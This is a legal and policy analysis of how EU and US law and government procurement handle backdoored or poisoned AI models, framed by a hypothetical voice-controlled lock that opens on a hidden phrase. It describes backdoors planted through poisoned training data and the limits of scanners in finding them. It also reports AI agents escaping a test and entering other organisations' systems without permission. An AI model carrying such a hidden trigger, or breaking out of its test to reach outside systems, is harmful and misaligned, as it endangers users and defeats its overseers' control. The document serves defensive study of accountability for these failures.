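The AI Act's reporting duties start later, after a "serious incident", so a dormant backdoor does not trigger them. A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

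Article 55 has applied to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk since August 2025. It doesn't set a deadline in days, but developers that sign the voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A break-in that altered a model's weights to add a backdoor could count as such a breach even before anyone used the backdoor. It would be harder to count poisoned text that the developer scraped from the web.

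Article 73 covers high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus did not change the article's deadlines, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 should have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. The home-security hub may never be classified as high-risk, and the small model inside it is far from qualifying as a systemic-risk model. If the hub is not high-risk, neither article would apply, even after the burglary.

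For systems that *are* high-risk, Article 20 will be more useful than Article 73. It requires a provider that learns its system presents a risk to investigate immediately and inform the authorities. "Risk" here includes potential harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the provider of a recruitment system found that a hidden phrase sent any application to the top of the list, it would probably have to report this even if no applicant had used the phrase. This duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

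### State and federal duties in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026, before it took effect, to bring it closer to California's law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories require actual harm. One of these is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.

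The fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A dormant backdoor would rarely qualify, because the model has not yet deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may be unable to tell whether an event meets these conditions until it has done the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. This objection applies strongly to backdoors, because their purpose may be unknown until someone triggers them.

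Size excludes the home-security model in any case. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Using the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with 4 billion weights would reach that only after

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4 billion) ≈ 4.2 quadrillion tokens,

which is about a thousand times as many as it would need to reach the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. And if a frontier model did injure someone because of poisoned training data, its developer could argue that nobody had modified the weights without authorisation, since the developer ran the training itself.

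The older Consumer Product Safety Act may be more relevant to the hub. Companies must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if no one has been injured. The Commission's rules give them up to about ten working days to investigate before the 24 hours begin. But the Commission usually deals with products that burn, cut or choke people, and it could decide that a lock that lets a burglar in is a security problem outside its remit.

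CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will require companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report substantial incidents to CISA. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and then aimed for May 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, reporting to CISA is voluntary. Even after it does, a hospital that found a dormant backdoor would probably not have to report it, because the statute excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger information or systems.

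### What companies must tell investors

Since December 2023, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required companies with publicly traded shares in the US to disclose material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, and must disclose a material incident within four business days of that decision. It does not have to publish technical details that would hamper its response. It can delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

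The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence that "jeopardizes" a company's information systems or the information in them. This could cover a dormant backdoor in a system that a bank uses to approve loans. The definition fits the hub less well, because the customers' hubs are not the integrator's own systems. The rule does not apply to private companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) criticises changes in 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting. Banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the incident rule.

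*SEC v. SolarWinds* concerned a hidden compromise of ordinary software. Attackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, got into the process that built SolarWinds' network management program, Orion, and added a backdoor. Up to 18,000 customers installed the corrupted updates in 2020. By the White House's count, the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, so the backdoor stayed dormant for most of these customers.

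Two customers reported suspicious activity involving Orion in May and October 2020. According to the SEC's complaint, one of them asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything similar. An employee answered that it had not, then messaged a colleague: "well I just lied". SolarWinds did not change its general warning to investors that it might suffer a cyberattack. It disclosed the backdoor on 14 December, two days after the security firm FireEye told the company about it.

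The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023, and Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He held that the company's general warning was adequate and that the company did not have to update it after the two customers reported incidents whose cause it had not established. He also rejected the claim that the December announcement had misled investors. He allowed the SEC to continue only with its claim that the company's website had overstated its password and access controls. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

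So SolarWinds could have been held liable for fraud over its published statements about its security, but not over its silence about unexplained warnings. One trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and the events took place before the 8-K rule, which would now require prompt disclosure of a confirmed compromise on that scale. The rule would have made little difference in the months when SolarWinds had two odd reports and no explanation for them.

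In October 2024 four customers, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, also agreed to pay a total of about $7 million to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors about how the attack affected them. Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk although it knew that intruders had been in its systems. A deployer that finds a triggered backdoor in a purchased model could make the same mistake.

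### The federal statement of 9 October 2026

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, has demanded faster disclosure than most of these laws require. After Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems, the task force said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) presents the statement as a mandate.

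The task force's statement has little legal force of its own, because imposing a duty on private companies takes a statute or an agency rule made under one. The passage Eastland quotes does not identify a law, a recipient or a deadline in hours, and Eastland describes the threatened consequences as unspecified. The passage also does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether a dormant backdoor would count.

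A company would still be unwise to ignore it. The federal government is a major customer, and its prosecutors can investigate possible breaches of existing law. State attorneys general have gone further than the task force. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. A subpoena is legally enforceable, but an attorney general issues one only after hearing about the incident.

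These agent incidents are useful here only as evidence of how disclosure works in practice, since they were not training-time compromises. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of its models entering other organisations' systems. Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Two of the three organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the review missed a fourth case.

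Even a well-resourced developer can therefore overlook an incident in its own records. This is a weakness of any deadline that runs from awareness. If a company never learns of a backdoor because it doesn't examine its models, the 24-hour deadline for reporting it never starts. According to the European Commission's FAQs, Article 14 does not oblige manufacturers to look for attacks, although the Act's separate duty to test products regularly will require this to some extent from December 2027.

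### Warning people before a fix exists

Early disclosure can help attackers. In October 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the 24-hour rule would give many government agencies a live list of unfixed flaws. A spy agency could misuse the list, or a criminal could steal it.

The final Act partly addresses this objection. The first report contains few technical details. A CSIRT can delay sharing a report with other countries on security grounds, for example if the maker expects to have a fix soon. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA receives only an outline at first. These safeguards apply to reports between companies and authorities. They make a strong case for telling the authorities early, but whether to tell the public early is a harder question.

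A public warning about a flaw in ordinary software can tell thousands of criminals where to look. With a backdoor, the creator already knows about it and other criminals need the trigger, so a warning that leaves out the trigger helps them less. They may still be able to find it by running a scanner on the model if its weights are public, or by reading the doctored examples if the maker names the poisoned dataset. A warning might also prompt the creator to hurry to use the backdoor before it is removed.

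Whether to fix the problem or warn customers first depends on who can reduce the danger. If the integrator can disconnect the model from the lock through an automatic update, it should do that first and warn customers once the update has reached most hubs, which should take hours or a few days. If customers have to act themselves, for instance by switching off voice control, the integrator should contact them at once, because delay protects nobody. The integrator doesn't need to wait for a retrained model in either case, since retraining could take months. Once someone has used the backdoor in a burglary, the argument for secrecy is much weaker.

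### A timeline for the home-security case

Suppose the burglary takes place in an EU country in December 2026. The resident reports that the lock opened when a stranger spoke. Two days later an engineer plays the phrase to a hub in the laboratory, and its lock opens too. The integrator is now reasonably certain, so the reporting period begins. The right-hand column covers the case where the engineer instead found the backdoor with a scanner and nobody had ever used it.

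| Time after confirmation | After the burglary | Found by a scan, never used |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Inform national authorities under radio equipment law, if the hub breaches it and presents a risk | The same |
| Within 24 hours | Early warning to the CSIRT and ENISA | Nothing, unless the poisoning counts as a severe incident |
| Within 72 hours | Fuller report; also a GDPR report, if the integrator is legally responsible for the erased data | The same exception |
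| No fixed deadline | Inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users | The same exception |
| Day 3: an update disconnects the model from the lock | The 14 days for the final report begin | No duty to publish the flaw until December 2027 |
| Day 17 | Final report due | Nothing; if the poisoning counts as a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour report |

The GDPR row is uncertain because the photographs were stored only on a device in the family's home. If the integrator had no access to them and made no decisions about their use, it may not be responsible for them under data protection law.

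### People nobody has to tell

Even after the burglary, the reporting rules described here leave out several people and companies that could use the information:

- **The developer of the model**, until Article 13(6) takes effect in December 2027.
- **The data supplier.** Article 13(6) covers makers of components in the product, and the dataset is not in the hub. The supplier may go on distributing the doctored examples.
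- **The hosting platform**, which could otherwise remove the model or add a warning to its page.
- **Other integrators that used the same model.** The developer may not know who they are, and no general rule requires it to warn them. Some large developers have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but that agreement is voluntary and would not reach a small maker of hubs.
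- **Guests, carers and neighbours**, who may be in danger but are not users of the product.

If nobody has used the backdoor, the list may also include every household that owns one of the hubs.

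## What do government buyers demand of AI suppliers?

A government can require more of its suppliers than the law requires of everyone. No general federal statute in the United States requires an AI company to check its models for backdoors, but a federal agency can refuse to buy from a company that won't.

Such duties bind only companies that want the government's business, and usually only the government can enforce them. The resident in the home-security case could not normally sue the integrator for breaking a promise to a federal agency. The rules may still protect people outside the contract, because suppliers often sell the same model to everyone. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note on new defence requirements, suggests that these requirements could become de facto standards beyond the national security sector.

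### Data poisoning in the defence act

Those requirements come from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, which Congress enacted in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) concerns the Department of Defense's own practices. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy for securing its AI systems and models. The policy must address model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing systems so that they resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

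The next section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), concerns contractors and requires the department to develop a security framework that covers, among other things, insider threats, tampering, and supply chain risks "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes the data poisoning requirement to section 1512, but the term appears only in section 1513. The framework will apply to almost everything that goes into a model the department acquires: source code, weights, training methods, training data, and the software that developers use to test whether the model is trustworthy.

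Section 1513 does not bind contractors directly. The department must first write the framework, then require contractors to follow it by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for contracts, or by doing something similar. As far as feasible, it must base the framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive government information.

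CMMC is a better starting point for preventing weight theft than for preventing poisoning. A contractor could guard its servers perfectly and still train a model on a poisoned public dataset. To deal with that, the department would have to add checks on where the data came from and how the contractor tested the finished model.

The section covers only companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host its AI. Publishers of public datasets and developers that simply put their weights online have no such agreement, so the department could reach them only through its contractors. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and the department must weigh the benefits of new security rules against the harm of slowing AI development. A small model like the one in the home-security hub would probably be a low priority.

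The policy under section 1512 and a progress report to Congress under section 1513 were both due by 16 June 2026. A report on the department's existing AI security practices was due by 31 August. The public record does not make clear whether the department met these dates, and neither section requires it to publish the documents. The framework itself has no deadline. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and was not finalised until autumn 2025. Until the department changes its contract rules, section 1513 serves as notice to contractors of what they may have to do.

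### How the GSA clause took shape

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the federal government, has moved faster. It published two drafts of its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in 2026 before issuing a final text.

| | March draft | June proposal | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general | Large language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
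| Exceptions | None | Models in a "common commercial product" such as a word processor; incidental uses | Tools the contractor uses only internally |
| Companies further up the chain | The contractor answers for every "service provider" | Four roles, each with its own set of duties | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control rules remain, with an exception for fully open models |

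The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the contractor responsible for any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The June proposal replaced this with four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes:

- A *developer* designs, trains or makes available the underlying model.
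- A *system operator* hosts and runs it.
- A *system integrator* selects, configures and adapts it for a particular use.
- A *service provider* delivers the finished product to government users.

None of these definitions covers a company that only supplies training data. The phrase "makes available" might cover a hosting platform, although GSA probably meant companies that release their own models.

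The contractor had to pass the relevant duties down to each of these companies (known as flowdown) or obtain a statement from them that they complied. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the main clause barred companies from training models on government data and restricted human access to it. It also required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakened a model's safeguards or made its answers less truthful.

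Contractors objected that they could not make model developers comply. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that most contractors integrate or use models they do not own, and lack the technical access or bargaining power to change a developer's standard terms. The coalition wanted protection from liability where a developer refused to cooperate. Another trade association, PSC (2026), called flowdown unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

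These objections are largely right about free downloads, where the integrator cannot negotiate new terms. But the integrator still chooses which model to use and can test it first, so the objections do not justify excusing it from checking the model.

GSA dropped the four role definitions. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), duties now pass to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and the contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. Will quotes an Nvidia executive who had argued for this approach: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

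That principle works well for leaks, because only a company that handles government data can leak it, but it works badly for poisoning, which usually happens before the model reaches a government. Suppose a federal agency buys the home-security assistant for staff housing and the clause applies. The contract would bind the integrator, but the developer of Household-4B and the publisher of HouseCommands would probably not count as subcontractors, since neither handles the agency's data. The vetting duty would therefore not clearly require the integrator to examine either.

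The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests of a model's bias, truthfulness and safety. Such tests would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, as ordinary benchmarks did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Microsoft's scanner would have a better chance of finding one, but it needs the model's weights, and the June proposal expressly allowed contractors to withhold them. An agency that wants to scan a model should negotiate access to the weights before it signs, or choose a model whose weights are public.

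GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that doesn't require a completed formal rulemaking. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, and that a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement on the drafts. Contracting officers, who manage federal contracts, can also add it to existing ones. GSA planned to include it in its largest set of standing contracts from 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come, so the wording could change again.

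### Whether a poisoned model counts as an incident

The March draft required contractors to report a confirmed or suspected incident to the contracting officer and CISA within 72 hours of discovering it. They then had to send daily updates until they had resolved it, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. Pullin and colleagues found that the June proposal kept these requirements, but the two drafts seem to define "incident" differently.

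The March draft took its definition of an incident from a federal statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2). The definition covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes", without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers actual and imminent violations of law or security policy. An attacker who plants hidden behaviour in a model damages the integrity of any system that runs on it, so the definition probably covers a backdoor that nobody has used. A contractor could argue that a dormant backdoor does not jeopardise anything "imminently", or that the poisoning happened before the model became part of an information system. Those arguments would be weak for a model that an agency is already using, especially as the draft included suspected incidents.

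The June proposal had a narrower focus. GSA renamed the clause to refer to safeguarding data *within* language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the reporting duty as covering an incident "affecting the handling of government data". If contracting officers read that phrase literally, the duty would cover the following events.

| Event | March draft | June proposal |
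|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies an agency's prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Someone triggers a backdoor, and the model sends an agency's files to the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Someone triggers a backdoor, and the model gives an agency a false answer | Yes | Probably, because "government data" includes the model's outputs |
| The contractor finds a backdoor that nobody has used | Probably | Probably not |

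In June, GSA asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with changes to a model that could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". But the question was about foreign ownership and control, and American developers can also be victims of poisoning.

The final clause has two other notice duties that might apply, although neither fits a dormant backdoor well. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley. Supplying a model with an unknown backdoor is not obviously a violation, because the main duty concerning the model's answers is to make "reasonable efforts" to keep them factual and objective. The contractor must also report, within seven days, a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its outputs less truthful. A poisoned update could qualify, but a backdoor already present at delivery would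 not, because the model has not changed since then.

An agency can avoid these uncertainties by adding a sentence to its own contract that requires notice of any unauthorised behaviour found in a model, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Once notified, the agency can suspend use of the model at any time under the final clause. Its financial protection is weaker, because if it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

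### Powers to exclude a supplier

Two federal statutes let agencies exclude a supplier even if it has not broken any contract. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies to the Defense Department's national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system to spy on or disrupt it. A backdoor fits this description closely. Before it excludes a supplier, the department must assess the risk and find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It must also notify Congress.

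The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, gives a similar power to civilian agencies as well. Its definition covers sabotage by "any person", which avoids disputes over whether an unidentified attacker is an adversary. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but it can act first if national security urgently requires it. The supplier can then ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the decision.

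Neither statute requires the supplier to have known about the risk. An honest developer whose model contained someone else's backdoor could lose its federal business, at least until it repaired the model.

The Pentagon used both powers against Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to drop contract restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had not found a backdoor in a model. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252. She found it likely that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had misused a power that Congress intended for use against sabotage by adversaries. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the separate designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. It gave more weight to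 the government's control over its wartime AI supply than to Anthropic's financial losses.

Both rulings were preliminary, but they suggest how courts would treat a designation based on a real compromise. The supplier would struggle to claim government retaliation if experts could trigger the backdoor in a laboratory. Its better argument would be that the agency could have taken the less intrusive step of removing one version of one model instead of excluding the whole company.

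### Country of origin as a test

Other rules exclude AI because of where it comes from. Section 1532 of the defence act bars the Defense Department from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer, or covered nations, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research or counterterrorism. Section 6604 calls for guidelines that require intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

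GSA's draft rule in March was much broader, banning any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that this would be hard to apply, because a typical system might combine an American company's model with training data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from research laboratories around the world, and chips made in Taiwan. The June proposal instead focused on who controlled the model and whether a foreign government could interfere with it. It allowed incidental foreign components if they introduced no security risk.

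Refusing to buy from developers under a hostile government's control is a reasonable defense against one danger, that a developer corrupts its own model on that government's behalf. An agency that can only query the model cannot rely on testing to find such a backdoor, because the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers this kind of attacker.

For the other routes, a model's country of origin is a poor test. An attacker who poisons a public dataset can reach an American developer that uses it as easily as a Chinese one. Insiders can act against their employers anywhere, and the victim of the alleged sabotage at ByteDance was a Chinese company. Household-4B could have an American developer, run on American servers and still unlock the door, and an agency that checked only where the model came from would have learned nothing about HouseCommands.

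The final GSA clause makes a more useful distinction between "fully open" models, whose training code and data are public, and open-weight models, which are released without them. Contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of fully open models or other open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. The software industry group BSA had wanted GSA to remove foreign-origin restrictions on all open-source components. GSA's narrower exception is easier to defend because outsiders can search a fully open model's training data for poisoned documents, though they could still miss them if the attacker planted only a few hundred.

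### False assurances and the False Claims Act

A supplier that misleads the government about security can owe much more than the GSA clause provides for. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or causes another company to submit one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A false security assurance can make an invoice a false claim if the assurance was material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. Whistleblowers can bring a case on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An engineer who knew that a company had skipped its promised tests would have a strong incentive to report it.

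The government does not need to show that anyone exploited a security weakness. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and misrepresented their security. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not a breach occurred. A settlement is not a court ruling, but the same theory would apply to a dormant backdoor.

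If a supplier did not know about the backdoor, the case depends on whether it still acted "knowingly", a term that covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth but not ordinary carelessness. The integrator's liability would depend on what it told the agency and what it had done to find out whether the model had a backdoor.

| What the integrator told the agency | What it had done | Is it exposed? |
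|---|---|---|
| "We scanned the model and found no backdoor" | Ran the scan, which missed the backdoor | Probably not, because the statement is true |
| "The model has no backdoor" | Ran a suitable scan and believed the result | Probably not: the statement is false, but not knowingly |
| "The model has no backdoor" | Ran no test and had no other basis for the statement | Quite possibly, for reckless disregard |
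| "We scan every model before delivery" | Never ran a scan | Yes, if the promise was material, even if the model is clean |
| "We know of no vulnerabilities" | Avoided reading a warning about HouseCommands | Quite possibly, for deliberate ignorance |

An honest supplier is therefore safer describing its tests precisely than guaranteeing a clean model. The Act's materiality requirement could also protect it. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that a requirement was violated, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that wants to rely on the Act should state in the contract that security testing is a condition of payment, and should not ignore missing test reports.

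The GSA clause will produce more statements of this kind, because contractors can show compliance with records of their own vetting and attestations from subcontractors. A subcontractor that falsely attests that it tested a model could be liable for causing a false claim, while a contractor that honestly relied on the attestation may not be. Any money recovered goes to the government and the whistleblower, so people injured by the model have to bring their own claims.

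### Purchasing guidance in Australia and the European Union

Australia has relied more on advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's October 2025 supply-chain guidance, which is for organisations that build or buy AI, treats poisoned data and tampered models as risks that customers should manage with their suppliers. It covers what happens before a model reaches the buyer more fully than the GSA clause does. But the guidance is not binding by itself, so an agency that wants its supplier to check a model's origin has to put that in the contract.

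The European Union offers model contract clauses that public bodies can choose to use when buying AI, and it updated them in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems turns requirements of the AI Act, including those on data governance and cybersecurity, into contractual duties to the buyer. A city that buys a recruitment system in December 2026 could use the clauses to demand protection against poisoning a year before the Act's own duties begin. However, the clauses do not cover liability, so the city would still have to negotiate who pays if the system turns out to have a backdoor.

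## Who must pay under European Union product liability law?

The company that sold the home-security hub will normally have to compensate the injured resident, even if it took every reasonable precaution against a poisoned model. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective products harm individuals, and it expressly covers software. The company's best option is the development-risk defence, but this is weaker for products that receive updates, and Finland does not allow it at all.

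### When the new rules start

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market that day under neither the new directive nor the old one of 1985. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. A product is placed on the market when someone first supplies it in the EU as part of a business, including to a wholesaler. A hub that the integrator delivered to a wholesaler in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules, even if a family buys it in January 2027.

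The old rules would still help a family with such a hub, because they cover physical products. But they don't compensate for lost data, and they give claimants less help in proving their case. Suppose instead that the resident's hub first reached the market in January 2027 and the burglary happened a few months later.

Even then, the developer of Household-4B, the model inside the hub, could dispute which rules apply to it. The integrator's records show it was already using the model in September 2026. The Directive does not specify whether the hub's date or the model's date counts when someone sues the model's developer. The hub's date fits the text better, because a component maker is liable for making the finished product defective. But the developer would have a serious argument for the model's date, and if the old rules applied, it could add that software alone was not clearly a product.

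The directive also needs national laws to give it effect, and these are due by 9 December 2026. According to an August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by that month. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

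If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, expect French courts to do so. French courts may have to do this for some time, since France did not adopt the 1985 directive until 1998.

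### Why a model counts as a product

Article 4 lists software as a product, and the Directive's recitals give AI systems as an example. The Directive covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It is therefore broader than the Cyber Resilience Act, which generally leaves out online services that another company runs. If the hub sent its commands to a model on the developer's server, the developer could still be liable, because the Directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform a function. The recitals include the example of a voice assistant that controls other products.

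The Directive does not define software. According to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), this leaves room for future technology. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits a model well. A developer might still argue that a file of weights is only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. The recitals apply that exclusion to the content of media files and e-books, and to "the mere source code of software". But an e-book can affect something only after a person reads it, whereas a computer can run the weights and open a lock without anyone reading them.

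As under the Cyber Resilience Act, the argument hardly matters for the maker of the hub, which is a product in any case.

### Whether a dataset is a component

HouseCommands, the public dataset that the attacker poisoned, is harder to classify. If it is a component, its publisher could be liable as a component manufacturer.

Training data is arguably a component, because the definition includes raw materials and any intangible item "integrated into, or inter-connected with" a product. Training data resembles a raw material, since a developer uses it to make a model and its flaws can end up in that model. Under the recitals, a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system can also be a component.

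Two good arguments support the other side. First, a dataset of voice commands is the content of digital files, and the recitals class such content as information. The exclusion for information follows the approach the EU's Court of Justice took in 2021, when it held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Second, the hub does not contain the dataset and works without it, whereas a navigation system needs its traffic data all the time.

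A court will therefore probably treat a stand-alone dataset as information. A data supplier would be at greater risk of liability if it sold a live service that the hub relied on, or delivered the data together with a program that processed it. The publisher of HouseCommands has a further defence if it gave the data away outside any business, because it placed nothing on the market.

This exclusion does not stop the resident from claiming, because the model and the hub are products. It mainly hurts the integrator and the developer, who may be unable to recover the cost from the publisher.

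### Which companies the resident can sue

Article 8 determines who is liable. The integrator is the manufacturer because it developed the hub and put its name on it. Its liability includes harm from a defective component it built into the hub, so it cannot send the resident to the developer instead. The developer is separately liable if its model was defective and made the hub defective.

| Party | Liable to the resident under the Directive? |
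|---|---|
| Integrator | Yes, as manufacturer of the hub |
| Developer that supplied the model as part of its business | Yes, as manufacturer of a component |
| Developer that supplied open-source software outside any business | No |
| Publisher of HouseCommands | Probably not |
| Hosting platform | Generally not |
| Importer of the hub | Yes, if the integrator is outside the EU |
| Shop | Only if the resident cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
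| Landlord who installed the hub | Generally not; national negligence or contract law may apply |

As under the Cyber Resilience Act, a free model is exempt only if the developer supplied it outside any commercial activity, and the Directive counts some free supplies as commercial. The legislators gave the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Releasing free weights to win customers for paid services looks similar. A company that did this could cite another recital in its defence, under which putting open-source software on an open repository is not normally a commercial supply. Januschewsky, who builds his own software tools, suspects that the business context of a free tool matters more than its price. A university that publishes weights purely for research is in a much safer position.

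If the developer is exempt, the integrator alone is liable for defects in the free model. The recitals provide for this explicitly, and the German government included it in its bill. This seems fair to the resident, who never chose the model. An integrator that saves money by using a free model therefore takes on a risk it might have shared with a commercial supplier.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and resells it can also become a manufacturer if the change is substantial and the original developer did not authorise it. The company escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect, which is hard to prove after fine-tuning.

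Hosting platforms are liable in the same way as shops only if they let consumers make contracts with traders and give the impression that they supply the product themselves. A site where developers upload free models under their own names does neither. Denmark plans stricter rules for distributors. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the Danish bill would make distributors pay for harm from a product unless they can show that they were not at fault, and it also covers negligence by companies further up the supply chain.

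### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. In the home-security case, the losses divide as follows.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Medical costs, and income lost because of the injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| Family photographs erased from the hub | Yes, for financial loss; distress depends on national law |
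| Business files erased from the hub | No |
| A laptop for work and private use, broken in the struggle | Yes |
| A camera used only for work, broken in the struggle | No |
| The hub itself | No; the buyer can rely on sales law |
| Jewellery that the intruder stole | Uncertain, because the Directive mentions damage and destruction but not theft |

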